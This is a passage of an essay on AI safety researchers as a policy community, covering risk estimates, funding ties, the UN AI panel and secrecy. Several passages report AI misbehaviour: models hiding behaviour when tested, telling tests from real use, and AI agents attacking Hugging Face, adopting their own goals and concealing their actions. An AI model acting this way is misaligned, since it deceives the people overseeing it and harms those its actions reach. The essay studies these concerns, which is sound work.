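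People in the safety field don't agree on the odds either. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) quotes an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times) reports one that Hinton gave the BBC. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes much higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. NDTV also reports an estimate by more than 270 experts for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, apparently from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts from universities, companies and non-profit groups.

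| Who | What would happen | By when, and on what condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No date | 10% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| More than 270 experts | Over a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion | Within five years, without further safeguards | 10% |
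| Irving | Extinction | No date given | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Four sources give a figure of 10 per cent, but they do not all mean the same outcome, so an official could easily mistake the shared number for agreement. Unlike Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates, the MIT estimate could come true in a world that carries on much as before, since a single bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. The higher numbers are not directly comparable either, because Williams assumes that governments do nothing. Other researchers give no number. Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety work at the American AI Safety Institute, sees "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control of AI very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

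Some prominent scientists reject the theory behind warnings of AI catastrophe, rather than the estimated odds. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, thinks that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, which will spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but businesses could still be slow to adopt them.

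Safety researchers therefore share a theory of how the danger could arise but disagree about how likely it is and when it might come. Haas's concept of causal beliefs also covers what a policy would achieve, and researchers agree less about this. Field's interviewees proposed different remedies, and some explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem.

### Notions of validity

Safety researchers check claims in at least four ways, and a claim that passes one check can easily fail another.

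Peer reviewers judge whether a paper's methods support its conclusion, but they rarely repeat the experiment. Their approval is easier to get at some venues than others. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. The system is impressive engineering, but the paper's acceptance raises doubts about how rigorous workshop reviews are.

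Model evaluations test an AI system directly. They can show that a model is able to help with a weapon, but they provide much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model shows no bad behaviour in 1,000 independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A model that millions of people use could still fail thousands of times. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which researchers who study deception doubt. They think a clean result could even be a sign that the model hides its behaviour well.

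The wording of a forecasting question can affect the answer more than the expert's knowledge does. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. It is hard to see how machines could do every task half a century before they could do every job, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys, along with the risk that enthusiasts are more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who led the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings.

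Forecasts are also hard to compare. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), in August 2025 experts and experienced forecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. These forecasts concern different events, so both could be well judged.

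Forum posts have the lowest formal standing, but they sometimes serve as review. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported the results of its expert panel in 2025, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that it had wrongly presented some answers as probabilities. The panellists had estimated how many of their colleagues would later say that a given scenario best matched reality. The average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose the scenario of rapid progress, which is different from giving that scenario a 23 per cent chance. The institute corrected its report, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. A journal might have taken a year to print the same correction. But nobody on the forum is obliged to check posts, so a mistake can stay up indefinitely if no reader takes an interest in it.

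Navaie proposes a common standard, starting from the observation that safety researchers have something harder to prove than other AI researchers. Most AI researchers show that a system can do a task and report how well it does on average. Safety researchers have to show that a system won't do something, even when people try to provoke it, and they care about the rare worst case. They learn more from the 0.1 per cent of cases that went wrong than from a score of 99.9 per cent. In his pilot of ten papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met his test for openness.

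Navaie's code has eight principles, among them independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and laboratories would score papers against them at three levels. He adds four levels of disclosure and a procedure for settling disputes about dangerous information, to reconcile openness with the need to keep dangerous or commercially sensitive details private. Seven further rules should make the scores harder to game. He tried the scoring on eight existing papers and reports a kappa of 0.79. This is a good result on a measure of agreement between raters where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It shows that people can apply the code consistently, but not that papers with high scores are more often right. Navaie recognises that the first laboratory to adopt the code would take on burdens that its competitors avoid.

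If the field needs such a proposal in 2026, it does not yet have the shared standards that Haas had in mind. Haas also expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw their advice if the evidence undermined their causal beliefs, and it is encouraging that Chan and colleagues say what evidence would undermine theirs. If company records showed that r was below 1, or that experiments needed ever more computing power as models grew, the case for a software-driven explosion would mostly collapse. Few experts on any political subject are so specific about how they could be wrong. We will learn whether they would withdraw their advice only if the companies release the records and the records contradict the theory.

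### The policy enterprise

The researchers who make the strongest demands want a halt to the development of superhuman AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds such a system with present methods, everyone will die. On their view, no amount of testing would make building it acceptable. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to bomb data centres that break an agreed limit on computing power.

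Others want a slower pace, including Dario Amodei, whose essay of September 2026 called for coordination across the industry. AI researchers in general have been evenly divided on this question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that respondents to the 2023 round of the survey disagreed about pace but broadly supported more safety research. In the 2024 round, when respondents chose the global pace that would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower. Of the same respondents, 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety.

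Opinion may have changed since then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what seems to be the same survey but reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. With 103 respondents, the margin of error would be about nine points either way even for a random sample, and the question was different from the one AI Impacts asked, so comparing the two surveys gives at most a hint that opinion has changed.

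Testing and disclosure are the least that safety researchers ask for, and Chan and colleagues make them their first priority. They want governments to consider requiring companies to give officials and outside auditors standard figures, such as how much of the companies' research AI systems do and how fast those systems are improving. Companies would also report how people supervise the systems and what has gone wrong, and independent bodies could check these claims. The other two priorities are to develop ways to "steer and constrain" an intelligence explosion and to prepare society for its effects. A researcher who wants a halt and one who only wants better emergency plans could both endorse these priorities, which is probably why they are worded so broadly.

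People can support disclosure without agreeing on how fast AI should advance. Those who want to slow AI need to know how fast it is moving, and those who don't can hope to be proved right by the figures. Those who want a halt have more reason to hesitate. Yudkowsky might accept disclosure as a first step, or he might object that audits make an unsafe laboratory look safe. On balance, the researchers have a common policy enterprise, but it covers only finding out what the companies are doing, and they haven't agreed on a limit to put into a treaty.

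### How much disagreement negotiators will exploit

The arms control experts Adler studied were also divided into factions, yet they helped to shape the ABM Treaty. This is the best historical reason to think that AI safety researchers could succeed without resolving their disagreements, but the comparison is slightly too favourable to them. The arms control factions agreed that missile defence was dangerous, and that belief implied one treaty term, a limit on interceptors. The belief that automated AI research is dangerous could lead to a reporting rule, a speed limit or a ban. Adler also wrote after the treaty, when it was easy to see which common ground had mattered. In 1964 the factions may have looked as divided as AI safety researchers do now.

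A community can survive any amount of disagreement as long as its members would still give negotiators the same answer. One reader replied to Hanania that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for much the same response. That depends on how much would be lost by responding. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, a disclosure rule a loss of 1 and a halt a loss of 25. If either measure would prevent the catastrophe, the rule is worth having for anyone who puts the danger above 1 per cent, and the halt only for those who put it above 25 per cent. In the December 2024 survey, about three-quarters of AI researchers put the chance at 1 per cent or more, 51 per cent at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more. With that spread of opinion, a broad majority would favour the rule but only a minority would favour the halt.

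The example is too simple, because no disclosure rule would remove the whole danger and people also disagree about the costs. But it explains how the same researchers can look united in one negotiation and deeply divided in another. A government that opposes a rule on what companies must report will have trouble finding a safety researcher who agrees, and will have to go outside the field to someone like LeCun. In negotiations over a limit on the size of AI models, the same government can choose among respected safety researchers who want a ban, a moderate limit or no limit yet.

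A government's choice of an adviser from outside the field shows only that sceptics exist, as they did for ozone. Safety researchers would be too divided to count as one community if opposing delegations cited people from within the field in support of opposite versions of the same clause, as the European and American authorities did with their experts on cattle hormones. The evidence would be stronger still if a government replaced one safety researcher with another and then changed its position to match the new adviser's. If ministers had already decided what they wanted, the change of position would come before the change of adviser.

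The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't show which side of the limit the researchers are on, because it left out pace. A clause on pace would have been a better test, because the government would have had to choose between experts to write it.

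## How funding affects experts' standing with governments

Funding can affect experts' influence in three ways. It can determine which questions they study, make them depend on a funder, and give their opponents a reason to distrust them. Suppose a maker of speed cameras pays for research by doctors who want a low speed limit outside a school. If the company funds only studies of speed, nobody learns much about the danger from parked vans, even if every study is honest. If the doctors find that cameras don't work, they may keep quiet for fear of losing the next grant. And even if their findings are sound, a hostile councillor may be able to discredit them just by mentioning who paid.

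Each effect would leave different evidence. If a funder selects the questions, the topics people study will follow its priorities, but researchers it funds should answer a given question the same way as researchers it doesn't. If researchers depend on the funder, their answers will differ from those of other researchers, or unwelcome results will go unreported. If funding causes distrust, officials will rate the same piece of work lower once they learn who paid for it.

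### Who pays, and how much

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Its main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Rough estimates for 2024 put outside funding for AI safety research at $110 million to $130 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave about $64 million. Reich, a Stanford philosopher, had just spent nine months at the US AI Safety Institute when he gave a talk at the research group FAR.AI, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025). He asked whether his hosts had Open Philanthropy money and called it "a good bet whenever one shows up".

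Government institutes' budgets vary widely. Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy gave in 2024. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. According to Reich, Congress never authorised or funded the American institute, which ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department. He slightly overstates this, since the 2024 budget let the department spend up to $10 million on it.

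AI companies probably spend more on safety research than the philanthropists do, but they don't publish comparable figures, and each company decides for itself what counts as safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its existing computing power to a team working on how to control very advanced AI, and dissolved the team within a year. Companies also fund research outside their own labs. In early 2026 OpenAI gave £5.6 million to a British government fund for alignment research.

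| Money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Outside funding for AI safety research | 2024 | $110–130 million |
| Open Philanthropy's part of it | 2024 | about $64 million |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | each year | about £66 million |
| American AI Safety Institute | 2024 | up to $10 million |
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI and by Anthropic | 2025 | about $3 million each |
| Federal lobbying by Meta, on all subjects | 2025 | about $26 million |
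| Raised by Leading the Future, a campaign group | 2025 | $125 million |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, a campaign group | February 2026 | $20 million |

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the main backers of Leading the Future, which opposes candidates who want strict state laws on AI. In one year it raised about as much as all the outside funding for safety research in 2024. If funding alone determined influence over governments, the companies would have more of it than safety researchers. But company money also goes to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards.

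Safety research may also come to depend more on money made from AI. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and some of it will probably go to this field. A researcher paid from that money could find it awkward to argue that Anthropic should stop.

### The fellows in Washington

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* started the best-known dispute about this money on 13 October 2023. The article reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 and given nearly $3 million for its first group. A 1970 US law allows outside organisations to pay for government staff in this way. Stanford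 paid Reich's own salary, and he considered costing the government nothing one of his chief qualifications.

The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that develop advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also supported think tanks that Congress consults. It had given the RAND Corporation $15.5 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million since 2019.

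Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network would draw Congress's attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also said that licences would favour the few companies able to meet the conditions. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest, because the funder had ties to companies that the new laws would affect. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of Open Philanthropy's officers sat on Anthropic's board.

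Open Philanthropy replied that it played no part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it also funded people who did not share its worries about catastrophe. It also said that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said it pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. The senators' offices said senators made the decisions, and Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

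The reply about screening is the weakest. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it expected no particular worldview. A funder that selects people this way doesn't need to instruct them afterwards, because someone who already worries about engineered viruses will raise them in a meeting unprompted. Moskovitz's promise answers the charge of personal greed, but his philanthropy would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

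The claim that the network served the companies' commercial interests is not much stronger. Sam Altman had asked Congress for licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners", so a network working for both companies would have had trouble choosing a side. The most suggestive detail is that Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, sent out a detailed licensing proposal in April, the month of RAND's first grant that year, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. To test that, we would need to know what Alstott thought about licensing before that grant.

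Fortune (2023) repeated the accusation four days later, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later did the same. In December 2023, leading members of the House Science Committee from both parties questioned the government's plans to fund outside groups through the new AI Safety Institute, and complained that much research in the field is self-referential and lacks criticism from other experts. The committee had a Horizon fellow, but if the fellows were meant to make Congress trust safety researchers, this one had not succeeded.

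Two of the ties that Politico described soon ended. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, left the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's officer later left the company's board. The licensing plan did not become law. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors and so has a reason to present it favourably, but the fellows' careers are easy to check. Their careers show that the money put people into government and kept them there, but not what those people changed.

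Both sides blamed Congress for having so few technical staff. Zwetsloot said he hoped funded fellowships would one day be unnecessary. A senator who refuses a funded fellow may well rely on free help from a company's lobbyist instead.

### The UN Panel's members and donors

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI gets most of its expertise from people whom the UN does not pay and who draw salaries elsewhere. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, Oweke counted four of the panel's 40 members whose main jobs were at large American technology firms. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, doubted that the panel could stay free of the companies' influence, and noted that some of the companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

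He did not name the four, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, who is also a Stanford professor. A broader count of commercial ties would also include Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank; Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business; and Román Orús, who co-founded a company that sells AI and quantum software.

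The UN General Assembly set the Panel's conflict-of-interest rules in the resolution that created it, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so after their appointment. No more than two members may share an employer or a nationality, and none may work for the UN. The resolution also calls for donors' contributions to be public. A UN draft from June 2025 only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests. The next draft required disclosure but dropped an explicit mention of "potential and perceived" conflicts.

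The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that Panel members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings, according to its FAQ on the Panel.

These rules define what members must disclose, but the resolution does not specify who judges the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or when a member must stand aside. Oweke reports that governments could not agree on detailed principles and left the Panel to write its own procedures. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, one delegate urged them to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreement, and to publish the result, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

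In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the report named the Panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which is backed by an eBay founder's fortune) without giving amounts or conditions, and that nobody had published the members' declarations of interest. They added that this is "not evidence of capture". The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a standing committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to follow the Agency's more open practice and to have rules on when members must stand aside.

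The critics have interests too, which they disclosed. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel. Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network, but it still published the article, which criticizes Omidyar's funding.

The Panel has good reason to include company scientists. A body that assesses the most advanced AI systems needs members who know how companies build them, and the four company scientists among its 40 members can't outvote the rest. But the Panel's first report presented a "broad consensus" rather than the result of a vote, and a few determined members can soften a consensus more easily than they can win a vote. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone tried to soften the report, because they have no drafts or minutes to check.

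The Panel's published work gives a little evidence against softening. In September 2026 it issued a brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's summary, the Panel found that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Google and Meta train their models in broadly similar ways, so no company with an employee on the Panel had much to gain from this finding. However, the draft may have been harsher than the published brief.

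On the day of the brief, Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, told reporters that "investing in fear is not that helpful", as AFP reported in *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. We can't attribute this view to her salary, because the Panel's two co-chairs, who aren't paid by a technology company, said much the same thing. Maria Ressa, a journalist, criticised apocalyptic language at the same event, and Yoshua Bengio warned against shouting.

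Ties to states and donors have caused trouble, as has employment by companies. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Ukraine abstained from the vote on the appointments and alleged that the expert Russia had nominated had a potential conflict of interest because of his post at a state-owned bank. On 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel published findings that were bad for OpenAI, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel was close to donors who had also put money into OpenAI and Anthropic. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that such allegations can undermine a report "however competent a panel may be".

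The risk is greater where experts help to enforce a law. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a submission on the European Union's AI panel by the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, argues that AI companies could have decisions overturned in court if the experts behind them were not objectively impartial. The UN Panel makes no binding decisions, so a lack of impartiality could damage only its credibility.

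Companies have easier ways to get the UN's attention than through one scientist out of 40. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency convened an "AI for Good" commission whose members include the chief executives of Amazon and Nvidia and the president of Microsoft, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* (2026). Its co-chair is Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce and therefore Savarese's boss.

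### Sponsorship in medicine and tobacco research

Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled the evidence on how sponsorship affects the findings of drug and medical device studies in a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies reported that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

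The companies' studies were mostly no worse on the usual checks of method, so the bias probably entered elsewhere, for example when a company compared its drug with a low dose of a rival drug. Some unfavourable results were also missing from journals. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) checked 74 antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator against the published articles. The regulator judged 51 per cent of the trials positive, but 94 per cent of the published ones appeared positive in the journals.

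The effect was far larger in tobacco research. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on whether secondhand smoke is harmful. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

Doctors discount company-funded research, sometimes more than it deserves. In an experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), 269 American physicians read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funder. The odds that they would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the government had, even when the trials were equally rigorous.

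Nobody appears to have made a comparable measurement for AI safety. The closest study, by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla (2021), covered AI research in general. They found that most AI professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies, but they did not test whether those professors' results differed from others'.

Measuring how funding affects the results of AI safety research would be hard. Many drug trials test the same question, and a regulator's register shows which trials went unpublished, but AI safety papers mostly address different questions and there is no register of unpublished tests. It is also unclear which results funders want. A drug company wants its drug to work, but an AI company may want its model to look safe to customers and powerful to investors, and a foundation worried about catastrophe might welcome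 alarming results without asking for them.

Even a clear difference between funded and unfunded researchers would be ambiguous, because people who fear AI apply to foundations that share their fear. The AI Impacts survey gives some reason to think that funding did not cause the fear, since most of its respondents do not work on safety and many of them still take the risk of extinction seriously. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy, which could have affected the survey's questions but does not change who funds the respondents.

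A fairer test would compare company and government results for the same model and the same danger. Companies and government institutes have now both run safety tests on several of the companies' AI models. If the companies' results were consistently more reassuring, that would be the first real evidence in this field of the effect that Lundh and colleagues found for drugs.

### What money has been shown to change

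Funding has clearly changed experts' access to governments. Without Horizon's money, several Senate offices would have had somebody else working on AI, or nobody. If Stanford had not paid Reich's salary, the American institute might have lacked one of its first employees. Funding has also changed which questions get attention, since a foundation that provides half of a field's outside money can hardly avoid influencing this.

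The damage to reputation is real but harder to measure. Opponents have used the funding against safety researchers since 2023, and a congressional committee complained about the field two months after the Politico article. But the committee objected to the quality of the research, and might have done so whoever had funded it. No one has repeated Kesselheim's experiment with ministers or their advisers.

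There is no good evidence that funding has changed AI safety researchers' findings. This is only weak reassurance, because almost nobody has looked, and in medicine the effect of funding could not be seen in any single study. Safety researchers who want governments to believe them have more to gain than their critics from testing whether funding affects their findings. The UN Panel could begin with little extra work by publishing the declarations of interest that its members already have to write.

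## How company and state secrecy limits outside experts

Experts can list who pays them on a single page, but they often can't disclose the evidence behind their advice because it belongs to a company or government that wants to keep it private. Sometimes the experts themselves choose to withhold it.

AI companies usually use contracts to keep information confidential. A company lets outsiders test a model before release, and in return they agree not to reveal what they learn about how it works. Some of these contracts forbid evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, and Reuters reporters saw one such contract. An evaluator who broke the contract could be sued and would almost certainly lose access to the company's next model.

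State classification is backed by law and can last for decades, and people who break that law can go to prison. In a 1958 paper on a nuclear test ban, an American working group gave the range of warhead weights that the United States would have tested by the end of that year. The next three lines are still missing from the version in the State Department's published history.

Researchers may also withhold a finding because it would help someone do harm. People who discover a software flaw, for example, usually tell its maker first, so the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. OpenAI follows this practice for flaws it finds in other companies' products, though its policy sets no strict deadline for telling the public.

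These motives for secrecy easily mix. If a company blacks out a paragraph about how its model answered questions on viruses, the reader can't tell whether it is hiding dangerous instructions, a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

Secrecy shifts influence from outside experts to insiders. If an AI company tells a minister that its unreleased model could help an amateur make a weapon, a university biologist who has never used the model cannot confirm or refute this. The biologist may have excellent standards of validity, in Haas's terms, but has no evidence to apply them to, so the minister has to rely on the company's own scientists.

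Policymakers listen to insiders because only insiders have the evidence, but they don't necessarily believe them. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, who is in charge of technology policy at the European Commission, said that industry warnings about human extinction could be part of the companies' marketing, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She added that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't sell it. An outside expert who thought she was wrong would have had trouble proving it without the companies' evidence.

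### The Geneva Conference of Experts

In the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were considering a ban on nuclear tests, and the Americans wanted to be sure they could detect any violation. President Eisenhower refused to hold political talks until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called this a delaying tactic and said that technical experts couldn't solve political problems, but he gave way in May 1958.

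The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The West sent one team and the East sent four, although Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes the meeting as in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes an American delegation that reflected divisions at home. Ernest Lawrence opposed a ban, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and the chairman, James Fisk, was supposedly neutral. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, expected them to need no political guidance.

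The experts agreed that control posts could detect explosions from sound waves, seismic waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. The system included no specific means of detecting explosions more than 30 to 50 kilometres above the ground (The Press, *Geneva Report*, 1958). Underground tests were the hardest problem. The experts had seismic measurements from only one, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier. They still concluded that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, and on 31 October diplomats began to negotiate a treaty on that basis.

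That same month the United States finished the Hardtack II test series. Five of its underground explosions produced seismic waves strong enough to check the Geneva conclusions, and American seismologists found that small explosions were considerably harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. Fisk told senior officials that the new data were much more reliable than Rainier's (US State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*). A panel met in Washington on 6 and 7 January 1959 to look for ways to improve the system without adding more manned posts (US State Department, *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*). American negotiators presented the data in Geneva in early January, less than five months after the experts had reached their agreement. On 22 January the British Prime Minister told Parliament that the new information "throws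 doubt on the effectiveness of the proposed control system" for small underground explosions (Hansard, 1959).

Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data. They had some reason for suspicion, since all the data came from American tests and instruments and helped those in Washington who opposed a ban. When the scientists met again in November 1959, the Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, treated the 1958 report as binding and called the new findings mere "views".

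The two sides then drew different conclusions from the same explosions. The Americans proposed M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the size of the explosion in kilotons. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes and proposed M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons. At one kiloton, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one gives 4.2.

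That gap mattered because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, or about 68 a day, and the Soviet scientists eventually put it at 3,000, or about eight a day. Inspectors might be able to sort through eight suspicious tremors a day, but 68 would be much harder.

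The Americans also presented a theory that exploding a bomb in a very large cavern would weaken its seismic waves by a factor of up to 300. If this was right, a country could hide an explosion 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Albert Latter, who helped develop the theory, opposed a ban, and Fedorov asked why he had come at all. But the physicist Hans Bethe, who wanted a ban, also argued that the theory was sound. This is the behaviour Haas expected from members of an epistemic community, though it did not persuade the Soviet delegation.

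Barth found that the scientists divided along national lines on essentially every unresolved question, including the quality of a seismograph. Each government could now regard the other's experts as advocates. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Richards and Zavales write that a general perception that seismic monitoring was inadequate contributed strongly to the omission of underground tests.

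Secrecy was only part of the problem. The experts had concluded too much from one explosion, and the Americans shared their new results. But only the Americans could produce this evidence, and they did so after both sides had signed. The strategists who later argued against missile defences had an easier task in this respect, because their case rested on a theory that a Soviet scientist could work through on paper.

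### What outsiders can see of AI

Governments negotiating about AI are in a worse position than the diplomats of 1959, because most of them have no advanced models of their own to test. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, describes an "evidence dilemma" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

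Some of the report's most important evidence comes from AI companies. The report relies on their security analyses for the finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. It also notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Readers may not be able to see how close the test results were. The report cites many documented cases of scams, blackmail and faked intimate images, but finds little systematic data on how common they are.

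Even if outside experts could read the companies' files, they would still know less about the models than company staff do. Bengio and colleagues warn that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so even staff may be unsure what their own results mean. But staff can observe a model at work every day for months, which gives them more evidence than an outsider could gather with a week's access.

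METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has tried to check some of the companies' claims. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence, including its own tests of AI research ability and a survey of how people inside the company used its models. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work with Anthropic, and tried to mark each place where it had influenced the review. Other readers still have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, but METR doesn't sell the model.

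Reviews of this kind can affect what people debate. A November 2026 METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Researchers had made the general argument for years, but METR's report contained figures from inside a leading company.

### Two disclosures in 2026

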